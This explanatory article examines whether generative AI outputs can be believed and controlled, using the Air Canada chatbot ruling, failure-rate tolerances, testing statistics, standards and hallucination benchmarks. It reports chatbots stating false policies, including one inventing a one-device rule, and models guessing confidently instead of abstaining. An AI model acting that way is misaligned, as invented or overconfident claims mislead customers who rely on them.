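# Credibility and controllability of generative AI in large-scale use

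## What credible and controllable mean for a generative model

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images or other material after training on a large body of examples. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and many of the assistants that companies offer their customers run on generative models. Anyone deploying such a system, or judging whether it is fit to deploy, needs to know whether its outputs deserve belief (its credibility) and whether people can make it do what they ask and stop it from doing what they forbid (its controllability).

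A small Canadian legal case involved both credibility and controllability. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and that day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. Moffatt asked the website's chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced fares that some airlines offer after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its reply also linked to a page of the same website where the airline ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused the refund. In the small-claims decision *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Christopher Rivers, a member of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of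 C$812.02.

The chatbot's reply was false under Air Canada's own policy, which is a failure of credibility, and the airline had done nothing effective to prevent such errors, which is a failure of control. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told customers. Rivers took the airline to be claiming that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, called this submission "remarkable", and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

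Air Canada's chatbot was probably not a generative model. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how it worked, but National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations* reports that a spokesperson said its development predated the availability of generative AI. If it ran on a script, someone wrote the misleading sentence and could have deleted it. A generative assistant can produce a policy that nobody wrote. This happened to Anysphere, the startup behind the coding assistant Cursor, in April 2025. A user who kept getting logged out wrote to customer support, and an automated reply signed "Sam" said that each subscription covered one device. eWeek reported that no such policy existed. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) covered the incident as a warning to other companies.

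The difference may matter little in law. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a German appeal court's ruling against a medical practice over its website chatbot's misrepresentations. The judges in that case also rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party. Two decisions are weak support for a general rule, but both make the operator, meaning the organisation that deploys the system, answerable for the system's false statements.

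### How a generative model produces an answer

Mathematically, a generative model is a probability distribution that someone can sample. Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, define it as a family of distributions whose parameters training adjusts until the distribution approximates the one the training data came from. In use, the model receives a context *c* and draws an output from the conditional distribution *p*(*x* | *c*), the probability of each possible output *x* given that context. For text, the output is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model produces them one at a time:

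p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ | c) = p(x₁ | c) · p(x₂ | c, x₁) · … · p(xₙ | c, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of the next token given the context and all the tokens already drawn.

Suppose an airline's customer-service assistant runs on a generative model and handles a million conversations a month. A customer asks when to apply for a bereavement fare, and the reply so far reads "You can apply". The model gives the token "before" a probability of 0.98 and "after" a probability of 0.02. In about two runs out of a hundred, the software will draw "after". Every later token depends on that one, so the reply will probably go on to explain fluently how to claim after the journey. Because the same request can yield different answers, testers measure consistency, which means getting the same result when they run the same task again.

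An operator can set the software to always choose the most probable token. That removes most of the variation, but if some phrasing of the question makes "after" the most probable token, customers who use that phrasing will get the false answer every time. Rewording the question changes *c*, which can change every probability in the chain. Robustness means maintaining performance when the wording, tools or surroundings change but the task stays the same.

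The definition does not require a model's output to be true. *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (Huschens, Briesch and colleagues, 2023) describes chatbot training as starting with next-token prediction across a large, uncurated body of text. Developers then train the model on example answers written by people, and afterwards reward it for answers of the kind that human raters ranked highly. These steps can favour true statements, but only so far as the text, the examples and the raters did.

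People often steer a finished model through its context. A prompt is the user's input. A system prompt contains the operator's standing instructions, which the software places before the user's messages. The airline's system prompt might include the bereavement policy and an instruction to pass refund disputes to staff. The model processes both as tokens in one sequence, so a system prompt can make a reply that violates its instructions much less likely, but cannot by itself rule one out.

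An agent is a generative model that uses tools to act over several steps, whereas a plain chatbot only answers. At each step, the model outputs an action, and the software carries it out and adds the result to the context for the next step. If the airline let its assistant look up bookings and issue refunds, the assistant would be an agent, and its mistakes could include wrong refunds as well as wrong information. An early mistake also stays in the context and can cause errors in later steps.

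The airline's staff could not read a million conversations a month, so it would also need graders. A grader is a person or a model that marks outputs against a written criterion, such as "gives the deadline for bereavement claims exactly as the policy page does". A grading model is usually generative too, and makes its own errors.

### The two properties and how they come apart

Credibility is the degree to which outputs are true, supported by their sources and accompanied by confidence that matches their accuracy. An output can meet one of these conditions and fail another. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure, which the language model presents as current and a technician then follows. The answer is wrong even though it has a source. A model can also state a correct fact that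 its sources don't support. Both count as hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported statements that a model presents as fact.

The condition on confidence is called calibration, which means that a model's stated confidence matches its observed accuracy. Of the answers it gives at 80% confidence, 80% should be right. A model that is unsure can also abstain, either by declining to answer or by passing the case to a person. Pan and colleagues count abstention as reliable behaviour when the system has detected that its reasoning is incomplete or unsupported. That seems right for the airline, where waiting for a member of staff takes a few minutes but a false answer may cost the customer the price of a ticket.

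Controllability is the degree to which users and operators can bring about specified outputs or actions and prevent forbidden ones. Amo Alonso and Pavone describe it informally as reliably showing the specified behaviours and consistently avoiding undesirable ones, and control theory defines it formally by which outputs a given range of inputs can reach. The definition concerns what people can do, whether or not they do it. If Air Canada's chatbot was scripted, then it was highly controllable, and the airline failed to use the control it had. The definition also covers both users and operators, who may want different things. A customer who talks the assistant into promising a forbidden refund has exercised control at the operator's expense.

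A system can have either credibility or controllability without the other. Suppose the airline's assistant gives accurate, well-sourced and properly hedged answers, but ignores the instruction to discuss only the airline's own flights. The comparisons with competitors' fares and advice on sleeping pills it volunteers are accurate, so it is credible, but its operator cannot control it. Now suppose another airline's assistant follows every instruction on topic, length and tone, and repeats the policy text in its system prompt word for word, but someone pasted in last year's policy. The operator has almost perfect control, but the answers are false, and better control would not help until someone corrected the text.

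### Neighbouring words

"Reliable" is the term most closely related to both "credible" and "controllable". Pan and colleagues call a system reliable if good evidence can show that it will keep doing its intended job for a given length of time under given operating conditions. Operating conditions are the users, requests, tools, data and versions that a claim about the system covers. A claim of reliability also needs a written definition of failure, which determines the failure rate, the share of outputs, conversations or tasks that meet the definition. Credibility and controllability can each be reliable or unreliable in this sense.

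Average accuracy on a test is not enough to establish that a model is credible, because it doesn't show how the errors are distributed. Two assistants could each answer 98% of an airline's test questions correctly, while one makes scattered errors and the other is wrong about bereavement fares every time. A grieving customer asking about those fares would probably get a correct answer from the first assistant and a wrong one from the second.

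"Trustworthy" is broader than "credible" and usually also covers safety, privacy, fairness and accountability. The Chinese word 可信 (kexin) literally means "can be believed", but it is about as broad as "trustworthy" in 可信人工智能, the usual Chinese term for "trustworthy AI". Translating it as "credible" can therefore narrow a Chinese author's meaning. 可控 (kekong) is closer to its English translation, "controllable". In Chinese technology policy, however, it also appears in 自主可控, "independent and controllable", which refers to independence from foreign suppliers, not to whether a model follows instructions.

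### Actual and perceived credibility

Communication researchers have long used "credibility" differently, to mean the judgement readers form about a source or a message. That judgement can be wrong, and one experiment suggests it may depend little on where a text came from. In July 2023 Huschens and colleagues showed 606 people four short texts each, on the Academy Awards, Canada, malware and the US Senate. Two of each person's texts were openings of Wikipedia articles and two came from ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see all four texts in ChatGPT's interface, in Wikipedia's, or as plain text. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how well eleven adjectives, such as "accurate" and "honest", described each text.

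The median rating for competence was 4.33 for both kinds of text. Ratings for trustworthiness did not differ significantly either, and the interface made no measurable difference. However, participants found the AI-written texts clearer (a median of 4.5 versus 4.33) and somewhat more engaging, and read them slightly faster.

In the experiment by Huschens and colleagues, a display that looked like ChatGPT did not make readers more wary, and the AI's prose was, if anything, easier to read. These results do not fully support their concern about uncritical readers. The researchers had checked the AI-written texts and found no major mistakes, so participants were not wrong to rate them as trustworthy as Wikipedia. The experiment measured only perception, so it cannot show whether people would have noticed a false text. It also covered only four uncontroversial topics and used a model that is now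 several generations old.

For the airline, this means customer satisfaction scores are weak evidence of credibility, since Moffatt would presumably have rated the chatbot well on the day. An operator also can't count on customers to check the chatbot's answers themselves. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should have to verify one part of a website against another. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, report that a German court took a similar view in June 2026, when it held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the argument that users can check them.

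### What grows with wide use

A generative model can seem credible and controllable in a trial but become less so in wide use, which brings more requests, more varied requests, more change, and more reliance on answers that nobody checks. If 10,000 of the airline's million monthly conversations concern bereavement fares and 2% of those go wrong, 200 people a month get false advice. A tester who asked about these fares twenty times would still have about a two in three chance of seeing no error. Requests also become more varied as people find new uses. In OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), users six months after signing up sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task, although the count of tasks is cumulative and so could only rise. Changes over time in requests, data or the system itself, which engineers call drift, make earlier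 test results less applicable. Pan and colleagues recommend that operators retest the affected parts after any change to a prompt, policy, model or tool. Human checking rarely grows as fast as the number of answers.

AI is already widely used. Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reported in December that 25.0% of US business establishments use AI, based on Census Bureau survey figures. The figure for early May in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) was 19.8%. Figures from before November 2025 are not comparable because the Bureau widened its question that month from AI used in producing goods or services to AI used in any business function. The question also does not distinguish a firm that drafts its emails with a chatbot from one that lets a chatbot answer its customers. OpenAI says ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly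 users, though Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) notes that people with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once.

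## Setting the failure rates a deployed system may have

No operator can reduce a generative model's failure rate to zero, so someone has to decide which failures matter and how many of each are acceptable. A statement such as "the assistant is 99% accurate" is not enough for this decision because it omits what counted as an error, who asked the questions, and whether the tested version is the one customers now use.

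### The three parts of a reliability claim

Pan and colleagues describe a claim of reliability as consisting of a definition of failure, the operating conditions and evidence. They count unacceptable conduct as failure, including unauthorised actions, privacy breaches and unsafe use of tools, as well as wrong results. They also count a correct answer as a failure if the model reached it by invalid reasoning. That seems too strict for refund advice, since a correct answer does the customer no harm. The airline might still log such cases separately, because a model that reaches correct answers by luck will also give wrong ones over a million conversations.

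The airline's operating conditions might cover customers who write in English or French through the website and ask roughly the same mix of questions as customers did over the past three months. The conditions would also include the model version, the system prompt, the policy text and the tools. They should include customers who try to talk the assistant into a forbidden refund, since some will. A claim made under these conditions would not cover customers who write in Portuguese.

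Evidence comes from tests before release and monitoring afterwards, and it must include how much the system was used. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with self-driving cars that companies tested on California's public roads between December 2017 and November 2019. They counted a failure whenever a car left autonomous mode (a disengagement), which is not the same as a crash. Waymo had 224 disengagements and Zoox only 58, but Waymo's cars drove so much further that its rate was 0.083 per 1,000 miles, compared with 0.593 for Zoox. For the airline, the equivalent of miles is conversations. Fifty complaints about refund advice in 10,000 conversations is a rate 100 times higher than fifty in a million.

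The claim lapses when the system or its use changes, because the failure rate depends on more than the model. If *q*(*c*) is the share of conversations with context *c*, then

failure rate = Σ q(c) · P(failure | c)

where the sum runs over all contexts. A new model version changes the probability of failure in each context. An edited system prompt or policy page changes the contexts themselves, and a shift in what customers ask changes *q*(*c*). Suppose 5% of the airline's conversations concern refunds and 0.2% of those go wrong, which makes 10 failures per 100,000 conversations. If a winter storm grounds flights and refund questions rise to 20% of the total, the rate becomes 40 per 100,000, although nobody has touched the assistant.

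### Tolerances for the airline's assistant

The airline could group its failures by severity and set a tolerance for each group, meaning the highest failure rate it will accept. The figures below are invented.

| Severity | Definition of failure | Tolerance per 100,000 conversations | Failures a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | A correct answer breaks an instruction on length, tone or topic | 1,000 | 10,000 |
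| Moderate | A false statement costs the customer time but not money, such as the wrong opening hours for a lounge | 100 | 1,000 |
| Serious | Wrong refund advice: a reply contradicts that day's refund policy on who can claim, how much or by when | 10 | 100 |
| Critical | The assistant reveals another passenger's booking | 0.1 | 1 |

The tolerance for wrong refund advice is a judgement about harm. Moffatt's case cost Air Canada C$812.02, so if every piece of wrong advice cost as much, the tolerated 100 a month would cost about C$81,000. The airline would probably pay less, since most customers would never bring a claim, but customers who lose money and don't complain are harmed too. The airline should also find out how often its own staff give wrong refund advice, since the assistant replaces their service. The 200 wrong answers a month assumed earlier for bereavement fares would alone be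 twice the tolerance.

Pan and colleagues offer a simple measure that combines frequency and harm:

risk ≈ P(violation) × average severity of a violation

This is useful for comparing similar failures, but it treats 10,000 failures that cost a dollar each as equal to one that costs $10,000. Pan and colleagues note that most failures of AI agents are benign and a few are catastrophic. This is a good reason to set a separate tolerance for each level of severity.

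An assistant could meet all four tolerances by passing every question to staff, so the airline also needs to limit needless handovers, for example to 5% of the questions that the policy plainly answers.

How often the assistant may be wrong depends on whether anyone checks its replies. Suppose staff read each draft about refunds before it goes out and miss a share *m* of the wrong ones. The error rate that reaches customers is then *m* times the rate in the drafts. If customers may receive at most 10 wrong replies per 100,000 conversations, the assistant may produce up to 10/*m* wrong drafts per 100,000. If staff catch 80% of the errors, *m* is 0.2 and the limit is 50 wrong drafts. If nobody checks, *m* is 1 and the limit falls to 10.

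The airline would have to measure the 80%, because people tend to rely too much on automated output (automation bias). Checking also gives staff a chance to stop an error before it does damage, and some errors cannot be undone. Pan and colleagues therefore recommend limiting early use to tasks that a person confirms, and not allowing irreversible actions until the controls have been shown to work in service.

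### What a clean test can show

Suppose the airline runs *n* test conversations and finds no wrong refund advice. If each conversation independently has a probability *p* of failing, the probability of a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would happen only one time in twenty:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

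p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, a test of 500 conversations with no failures puts an upper bound of 3/500, or 0.6%, on the failure rate. At a million conversations a month, that rate would mean 6,000 failures, sixty times the airline's tolerance. The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't rule out 0.6%. To bring the bound down to the tolerance of 10 per 100,000, the airline needs 3/0.0001, or about 30,000, conversations with no failures.

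An assistant with a true failure rate of 1 per 100,000, one tenth of the tolerance, would still have about a 26% chance of failing such a test, because a single failure in 30,000 conversations is enough. With one failure the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, so the airline would need roughly 47,000 conversations to support the same claim. The airline should decide the size of the test and the number of failures it will allow before starting. Otherwise staff will be tempted to keep testing until the result looks acceptable.

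The airline can save effort by testing only where the failure can occur. If 50,000 of its million monthly conversations concern refunds, then 100 failures a month is a rate of 0.2% among them, and 1,500 refund conversations without a failure are enough to support that rate. This works only if the airline draws the 1,500 at random from real refund conversations, and the test misses any wrong refund advice that the assistant gives while discussing something else.

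All these figures assume that the test conversations are independent and that the grader catches every failure. Thirty thousand rewordings of a hundred questions are not 30,000 independent tests. Real failures also tend to cluster. In the California data, Pan and colleagues found that Waymo's monthly disengagement counts had about twice the variance that independent events would produce. After allowing for this extra variance, they could no longer distinguish Waymo's apparent improvement from no change, and concluded that monitoring should continue. If the grader misses half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/*n* and the airline needs 60,000 clean conversations.

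For the critical failure in the table, the rule of three requires three million conversations without that failure, or three months of the airline's traffic. Testing on that scale before release is hardly practical. The airline would do better to block the assistant's access to other passengers' bookings, and to use methods for forecasting rare failures as a further check.

### Numbers and procedures in existing rules

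Operators will find few official failure rates to adopt. The most detailed figures are in the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. It mainly targets services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and lists 31 risks, from inciting separatism to infringing copyright. At least 90% of a model's sampled outputs must be free of all 31 risks.

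An appendix of reference methods explains how to test this. The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering the 31 risks and updates it at least monthly. People check the answers to at least 1,000 randomly chosen questions, and software checks at least 1,000. Two more banks have at least 500 questions each, one with questions the model should refuse and the other with questions it should answer. In samples of at least 300 from each bank, the model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it is meant to refuse and no more than 5% of those it is meant to answer. The 5% limit serves the same purpose as the airline's cap on needless handovers.

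These percentages are not comparable with the airline's tolerances, because the test questions concentrate on the listed risks and ordinary customers' questions do not. The percentages also apply to the observed score, with no allowance for chance. A model whose true rate is 89% would reach 90% on about one in six samples of 1,000 questions.

The Standardization Administration of China sets no figure for accuracy in general and only tells providers to take technical measures to reduce errors. Gross inaccuracy is one of the 31 risks, but only for services with higher safety requirements, such as medical or financial information. A wrong deadline for a bereavement claim would probably fall outside that category.

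The Standardization Administration of China's *Artificial intelligence — Large-scale model — Part 2* (2025), a companion standard for measuring the abilities of large models, covers truthfulness and consistency but sets no pass mark. Testers use at least 200 items for each ability, run them three times and average the results. For many writing tasks, people score the outputs from 1 to 5. An answer gets 4 for truthfulness if its main facts are right but it has slight errors in details such as years or figures. A reply that gets only the refund deadline wrong might therefore score 4, although it would be a serious failure for the airline. Averaging also hides rare failures, since 199 scores of 5 and a single 1 average 4.98.

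The European Union's AI Act gives no numerical values in Articles 9 and 15, leaving those to providers, the organisations that develop AI systems or have them developed. The Act's main technical duties apply to "high-risk" systems. *Article 9*, on risk management, requires the remaining risk to be "judged to be acceptable" and providers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. *Article 15* requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", which the provider must declare in the instructions for use.

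The Act also requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, but again sets no share of errors that overseers should catch. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act for focusing on providers, which leaves it poorly equipped to address how design and context cause automation bias.

None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, education and credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI covered by EU product-safety law, the duties start on 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. An airline's customer-service assistant would probably not count as high-risk in any case.

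In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also offers procedures, but they leave each operator to choose its own failure rate. According to Pan and colleagues, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework covers accountability, the context of use, measurement and risk reduction. NIST's generative AI profile, a 2024 companion document, applies the framework to generative models. A 2026 NIST draft adds an evaluation method in which evaluators state the objectives, build tests for the context, apply the measurements and then question the resulting evidence.

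For controllability, the closest counterpart is ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), technical specification TS 8200. It requires a controllable system to show its state to a controller, meaning an authorised person or other external agent, and to accept and carry out the controller's instructions. Its scope covers a framework of principles and approaches, including ways to test whether control works, but not acceptable failure rates.

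The specification is still useful for writing failure definitions, because it separates whether a system works as specified from whether it is in a safe state. In its example, an AI system wrongly blocks a loan, which is a failure but not an unsafe state. The assistant described earlier, which repeats last year's policy, works as specified but is in an unsafe state because customers lose money. ISO/IEC also count uncertain states as unsafe, and warn that nobody can list all the possible outputs of a deep-learning model in advance. The airline could add its own failure definition, such as "the assistant keeps answering refund questions more than a minute after staff switch that topic off".

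### Whether rules should fix the thresholds

A fixed threshold gives outsiders something to check and stops operators from choosing one that their system already meets. If the law asks only for "appropriate" accuracy, a provider whose system scores 97% can decide that 97% is appropriate. The AI Act makes this harder by requiring providers to set thresholds before testing, but they still choose the thresholds themselves. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a guide to complying with the Act, treats whether accuracy and error rates are documented as a yes-or-no question, and whether the thresholds are suitable as a judgement that depends on context. Inspectors will find the documentation requirement much easier to enforce than the suitability of the thresholds.

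However, a single percentage can hide the failures that matter most. A question bank of the minimum size in the Standardization Administration of China standard could contain 50 questions on promoting terrorism. A model that failed all of them and passed the rest would score 97.5%, well above the required 90%. The standard also suggests improving the model with a bank of risk questions and then retesting it. If the same questions appear in the official assessment, the score will be a poor measure of how the model handles new ones. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Georgetown University group that published the English translation, also doubts that the stricter measures can be enforced when competition is fierce and models change rapidly.

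Another objection to fixed rates is that some failures do more harm than others. Ten wrong answers per 100,000 may be tolerable for refunds but not for drug doses, so a regulator who set one limit for both would get at least one of them wrong. A better rule would specify the method. It would require a written definition of failure for each level of severity, a tolerance set before testing, a sample large enough to bring the 95% upper bound on the failure rate below that tolerance, and publication of the result. Fixed rates make more sense for narrow failures that do similar harm everywhere, such as revealing one customer's data to another.

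Such a rule would be harder for small operators to meet. A company with 2,000 conversations a month would need fifteen months to collect the 30,000 conversations for a test. But at a rate of 10 failures per 100,000 conversations, that company would have only one failure every five months. It could reasonably argue for a looser tolerance and a smaller test if each failure did no more harm than one of the airline's.

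## Measuring whether outputs are true and honestly uncertain

A tolerance of 10 wrong replies per 100,000 conversations is useful only if the airline can tell wrong replies from right ones. A reply can be faithful to an outdated policy page and still be false, so testers measure truth, faithfulness to a document and calibration separately.

### Building and marking the tests

To check whether a model's outputs are true, testers need questions with known answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test by Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models. An automated agent wrote 6,000 questions from authoritative publications on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. It reworded or dropped ambiguous questions and filtered out easy ones, and each remaining question has one short, exact answer. The models get no search tools and are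 told that abstaining is better than answering wrongly. A grading model marks each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For a question about the heat content of coal coke, where the right answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and an admission of not knowing counts as not attempted.

Testers can also ask about things that do not exist, so that any confident description must be false. In *PhantomBench* (2026), models described a non-existent concept as if it were real in 33.4% of cases when asked what it meant, but accepted its existence in only 16.2% when asked whether it existed. The airline could do the same by asking about waivers it has never offered. A test that only asked "Do you have such a waiver?" would probably make the assistant look better than one worded the way customers ask.

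Faithfulness tests check an output against a source document instead of an answer key. Testers split the output into single claims and check whether the document supports each one. For example, "You can apply after travel, within 90 days" contains two claims, and Air Canada's policy page contradicted the first. The measured error rate depends on whether testers count claims or whole replies. If 1% of claims are unsupported and each reply contains ten claims, up to 10% of replies contain an unsupported claim.

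For calibration, testers record a confidence with each answer and compare it with how often the answers are right. Suppose the airline's assistant attaches a confidence to each of 1,000 answers about refunds:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Observed accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 540 | 90% | 5 points |
| 80% | 300 | 210 | 70% | 10 points |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 60% | 0 points |

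The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each group weighted by its share of the answers:

ECE = 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.06

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence *f* in each answer and its outcome *o*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/N) · Σ (f − o)²

A wrong answer at 95% confidence adds about 0.90 to the sum, and a right one adds 0.0025. The score for the whole table is about 0.146. Lower is better for both measures.

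A model can have a low ECE even when its confidence scores are useless. The assistant in the table is right 81% of the time, so if it gave every answer 81% confidence, its ECE would be zero, but staff could not use the scores to decide which answers to check. Its Brier score would be 0.154, slightly worse than before, because the Brier score also improves when a model gives its right answers more confidence than its wrong ones. Both measures become hard to use at the very high confidence that refund advice needs. To show that answers given at 99.8% confidence are right that often, the airline would again need 1,500 answers without an error.

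### Why models guess

For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. The paper traces such guesses to two causes, one in pretraining (the initial stage of next-token prediction) and one in how developers grade models afterwards.

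The pretraining argument compares writing true statements with recognising them. Divide all plausible statements on a subject into valid ones, *V*, and errors, *E*, and assume generously that the training text contains no errors. Now set a classification task in which each statement is equally likely to be valid text or a random error. A pretrained model can do this task if we label a statement valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The model's error rate when it writes then has a lower bound:

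writing error rate ≥ 2 × classification error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The ratio of valid to wrong replies, |V|/|E|, is small when there are many ways to be wrong. A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio is about 0.005. The term δ measures miscalibration as the difference between how often the model's own text and the training text fall above the probability threshold. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because when the two rates differ, rescaling the model's probabilities would fit the training text better. A model that misclassifies 10% of statements about birthdays will therefore produce errors in at least about 19% of what it writes about them.

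Birthdays are hard to classify because no pattern predicts them. For arbitrary facts like these, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) derives a simpler bound from how often facts occur in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The bound builds on Alan Turing's estimate that the chance of the next item being new is roughly the share of the sample made up of items seen only once. The 2025 work extends the bound to models that can reply "I don't know".

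Some hallucinations are unrelated to rare facts. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason in steps, spelled the word out and counted correctly. Models also repeat falsehoods from their training text.

Even so, a finished product need not hallucinate. A program that looked up a fixed list of questions in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, although it would be a poor imitation of the training text. Developers can train a model further to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual benchmark scoring discourages this. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise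 identical model that admits uncertainty. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining.

### A penalty that makes abstention worthwhile

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the test's instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

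p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

Answering beats abstaining when this is greater than zero. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, and the term *pt* cancels to leave

p > t

The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for the 0.75 threshold, apparently by mistake.) At a threshold of zero there is no penalty, as in ordinary marking.

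The airline could derive its threshold from costs. Suppose a correct refund answer saves C$8 of staff time compared with a handover, and a wrong one costs C$812, as in Moffatt's case. Answering is worthwhile only if 8*p* > 812(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the answer is correct, so *p* must exceed about 99%. The airline could then run the same test questions at several thresholds and check that the assistant abstains more often as the threshold rises, and that its remaining answers are right often enough. This tests whether the assistant's abstentions reflect its uncertainty, without requiring it to state a probability.

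The case for the remedy is so far mostly theoretical, since the 2025 paper did not include training a model under the new marking. As evidence, it reprints OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards preferred outputs. These results show that later training can damage calibration, but they don't show that benchmark marking was the cause.

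A penalty might also make a model more reluctant to answer in general, rather than better at recognising what it doesn't know. The models in *PhantomBench* that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test built from a database of linked facts, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave descriptions that matched the facts for 38.8% of questions, but Llama abstained more and hallucinated on 30.0%, compared with 58.7% for Gemma. So abstaining more can reduce errors without reducing correct answers. However, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5-Mini each declined about half the questions in the same test, a rate that would be too high for an airline's customer service.

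The scoring also fits short factual questions better than customer service. It penalizes a deadline that is wrong by a day as much as one that is wrong by a year, and it has no category for a useful clarifying question, such as which type of ticket the customer holds. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge both gaps. They also concede that the penalty would ideally reflect real harms, which vary too much between applications for a general benchmark to capture. A single operator can more easily set a suitable penalty because it can estimate the harm its own system's errors would cause.

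### What the AA-Omniscience figures mean

AA-Omniscience awards a point for each correct answer and deducts one for each wrong answer, so a model gains on average by answering whenever its confidence exceeds 50%. That threshold is far too low for refund advice. The net score ranges from −100 to 100, and a model that abstained on every question would score 0. That score would have placed it fourth among 36 models when the test launched in November 2025.

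Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong + partially correct + not attempted)

The denominator leaves out every question the model answered correctly, so the rate measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. People may easily misread it as the share of the model's answers that are wrong.

In early December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. It answered about 12% of all questions wrongly, which is the difference between those figures. It missed 21% in total, so its hallucination rate, the share of misses that were wrong answers rather than abstentions, was about 57%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, the latter at medium reasoning effort, had the lowest hallucination rates,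 at 4%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51% in September on the previous version of the test, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Artificial Analysis (2026) noted that accuracy had not fallen.

An invented example with 1,000 questions shows how the more accurate model can have the worse rate:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 800 | 500 |
| Wrong | 120 | 150 |
| Not attempted | 80 | 350 |
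| Hallucination rate | 120/200 = 60% | 150/500 = 30% |
| Share of given answers that are wrong | 120/920 = 13% | 150/650 = 23% |

Model A gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones than Model B, yet its hallucination rate is twice as high. Customers who receive an answer are better off with Model A. Model B more often abstains when it can't answer correctly, which would matter more if the airline's questions were much harder than the test's. Very small models can also get a low hallucination rate by abstaining. LFM3-1.7B had the third-lowest rate in December, at 8%.

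In the launch results, GPT-5 at high effort had 39% accuracy and an 81% hallucination rate, while Claude 4.5 Haiku had 16% and 26%. Jackson and colleagues call Haiku the more reliable type of model. But when either model answered rather than abstaining, it was wrong roughly half the time, so a user who received an answer had little reason to prefer either model.

The best net score on the original version rose from 4.8 at launch to 33 in Artificial Analysis' results from April 2026 and 44 in September. The firm then removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the 67 is not directly comparable. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now lists AA-Omniscience as one of nine tests in the firm's main index, so at least one prominent ranking penalizes guessing. Recent rates also range from 4% to more than 50%, even though the leading developers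 compete on many of the same benchmarks, which suggests that benchmark scoring does not fully explain guessing.

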